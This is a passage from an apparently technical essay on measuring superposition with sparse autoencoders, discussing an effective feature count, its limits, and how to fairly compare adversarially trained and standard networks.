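- Each latent corresponds to one feature.
- Features combine by simple addition.
- The magnitude of a latent's activation reflects its importance.
- Features contribute independent information.

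They expect the measure to work less well if features are hierarchical, many are active at once, the SAE reconstructs badly, or a few features are far more important than the rest. The last condition applies to the example of 1,000 features in 100 neurons. They also mention that some features may not be single directions. For instance, days of the week can form a circle in two dimensions. An SAE with a latent for each day would give ψ = 3.5, and whether this is superposition depends on whether one counts the days as one circular feature or seven separate ones.

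Treating F as comparative is a reasonable response, but it has a consequence they don't fully accept. If the absolute value of F isn't meaningful, neither is the boundary at ψ = 1, so one can't define superposition as ψ above 1. The measure could then show at most that one layer has a more diverse set of active latents than another.

Most of their experiments only need such comparisons. F fell steadily as they raised the dropout rate, most sharply in narrow networks. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise to pairs it hadn't seen in training. F also had a correlation of 0.91 there with the local learning coefficient, another measure of a model's complexity. Adversarial training tended to raise F in networks trained to distinguish two classes and to lower it in those trained to distinguish ten. Wider networks were more likely to show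 an increase.

The adversarial training results show that even comparisons can be hard. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons and found that adversarial training only reduced superposition, measured as the sum of squared weights divided by the number of neurons. This doesn't contradict Bereska and colleagues, because Elimadi only tested levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently removed features.

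In another experiment in the same paper, Elimadi gave 30 features an amplitude of 6 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. At the two highest levels of sparsity, the standard model represented all 100 features, while the adversarially trained model dropped only the 70 weak ones. If an SAE had recovered every feature at its true strength, the weak features would have had only about 7% of the activation mass. F would have correctly fallen between the two models, but only from 41 to 30, a 27% drop compared with the 70% drop in the number of features.

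Bereska and colleagues' dictionary size capped ψ at 4, which may also have affected their results. A layer that starts at ψ = 3 can rise by at most a third, while one that starts at 0.5 can rise up to eightfold. If wide networks tended to start with a lower ψ, the cap alone would make large increases more likely in them. The figures show counts relative to networks without adversarial training, so readers can't easily check whether wide networks started lower.

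### Conditions for a fair comparison

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) is another study of adversarial training. It doesn't calculate F, but it is a good example of how to compare two networks. Elimadi trained two networks further from the same copy of GPT-2, one with adversarial attacks and one without. The table lists what the study held fixed and why each item would matter for an effective count.

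| What to hold fixed | Why it matters for F | What the study did |
|---|---|---|
| The networks' own training | Other differences in training could change the features | Same starting weights and same billion tokens, in the same order |
| Performance on the task | A network that has lost an ability may have lost its features | 99.6% and 99.4% accuracy on the main task |
| Layer and dictionary size | Larger dictionaries split features | Same layer, 12,288 latents for each network |
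| Type of SAE and sparsity | Penalties and L0 change the shares | BatchTopK with an average L0 of 32 |
| Training of the SAE | It affects which latents survive | Same optimiser, number of updates and 300 million tokens |
| Data used for measurement | F depends on what the inputs contain | Same 10 million tokens of held-out text |
| Random variation | One SAE may be unusual | Three seeds for each network |

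The main task was choosing the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. On a second task, comparing years, the adversarially trained model scored lower (0.44 compared with 0.67). It also used fewer latents for that task, but Elimadi doesn't treat this as independent evidence, because the difference could reflect weaker ability.

Some properties can't be fixed in advance, so researchers have to measure and report them. One such property is the number of live latents, which was almost identical across the SAEs in Elimadi's study because none had more than one dead latent. Another is reconstruction error, which was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model. If the errors differed substantially, a lower F might only mean that the SAE had captured less of the model's activations.

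An effective count also needs the controls described in earlier sections: comparable dictionary lengths, a common activation scale if there is an L1 penalty, the same treatment of always-on latents, and samples with similar coverage.

Identical settings can still favour one network. An L0 of 32 may be right for one and too low for the other, in which case the second network's SAE will tend to mix features. Repeating the comparison at several L0 values and dictionary sizes would show whether the same network always has the higher count. Comparing layers of different widths is harder, because they can't have both the same dictionary size and the same number of latents per neuron. With the same dictionary size, the narrower layer has more latents per neuron and so a higher limit on ψ. With the same number of latents per neuron, the wider layer has a larger dictionary, which can represent more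 features in total. A researcher can do the comparison both ways and check whether the results agree.

Even in a fair comparison, the model that uses fewer latents may not have the simpler computation. In Elimadi's study, 26% fewer latents were active at the relevant positions in the adversarially trained model than in the standard one. Elimadi also measured how many connections between each network's components were needed to reproduce its behaviour on the main task. Reproducing 70% of the behaviour took 1,000 connections in the adversarially trained model and 512 in the standard one. At 85% both took 1,000, and at 95% the adversarially trained model took 2,000 and the standard model 16,000. Which model seemed simpler therefore depended on how much of its behaviour one wanted to explain.
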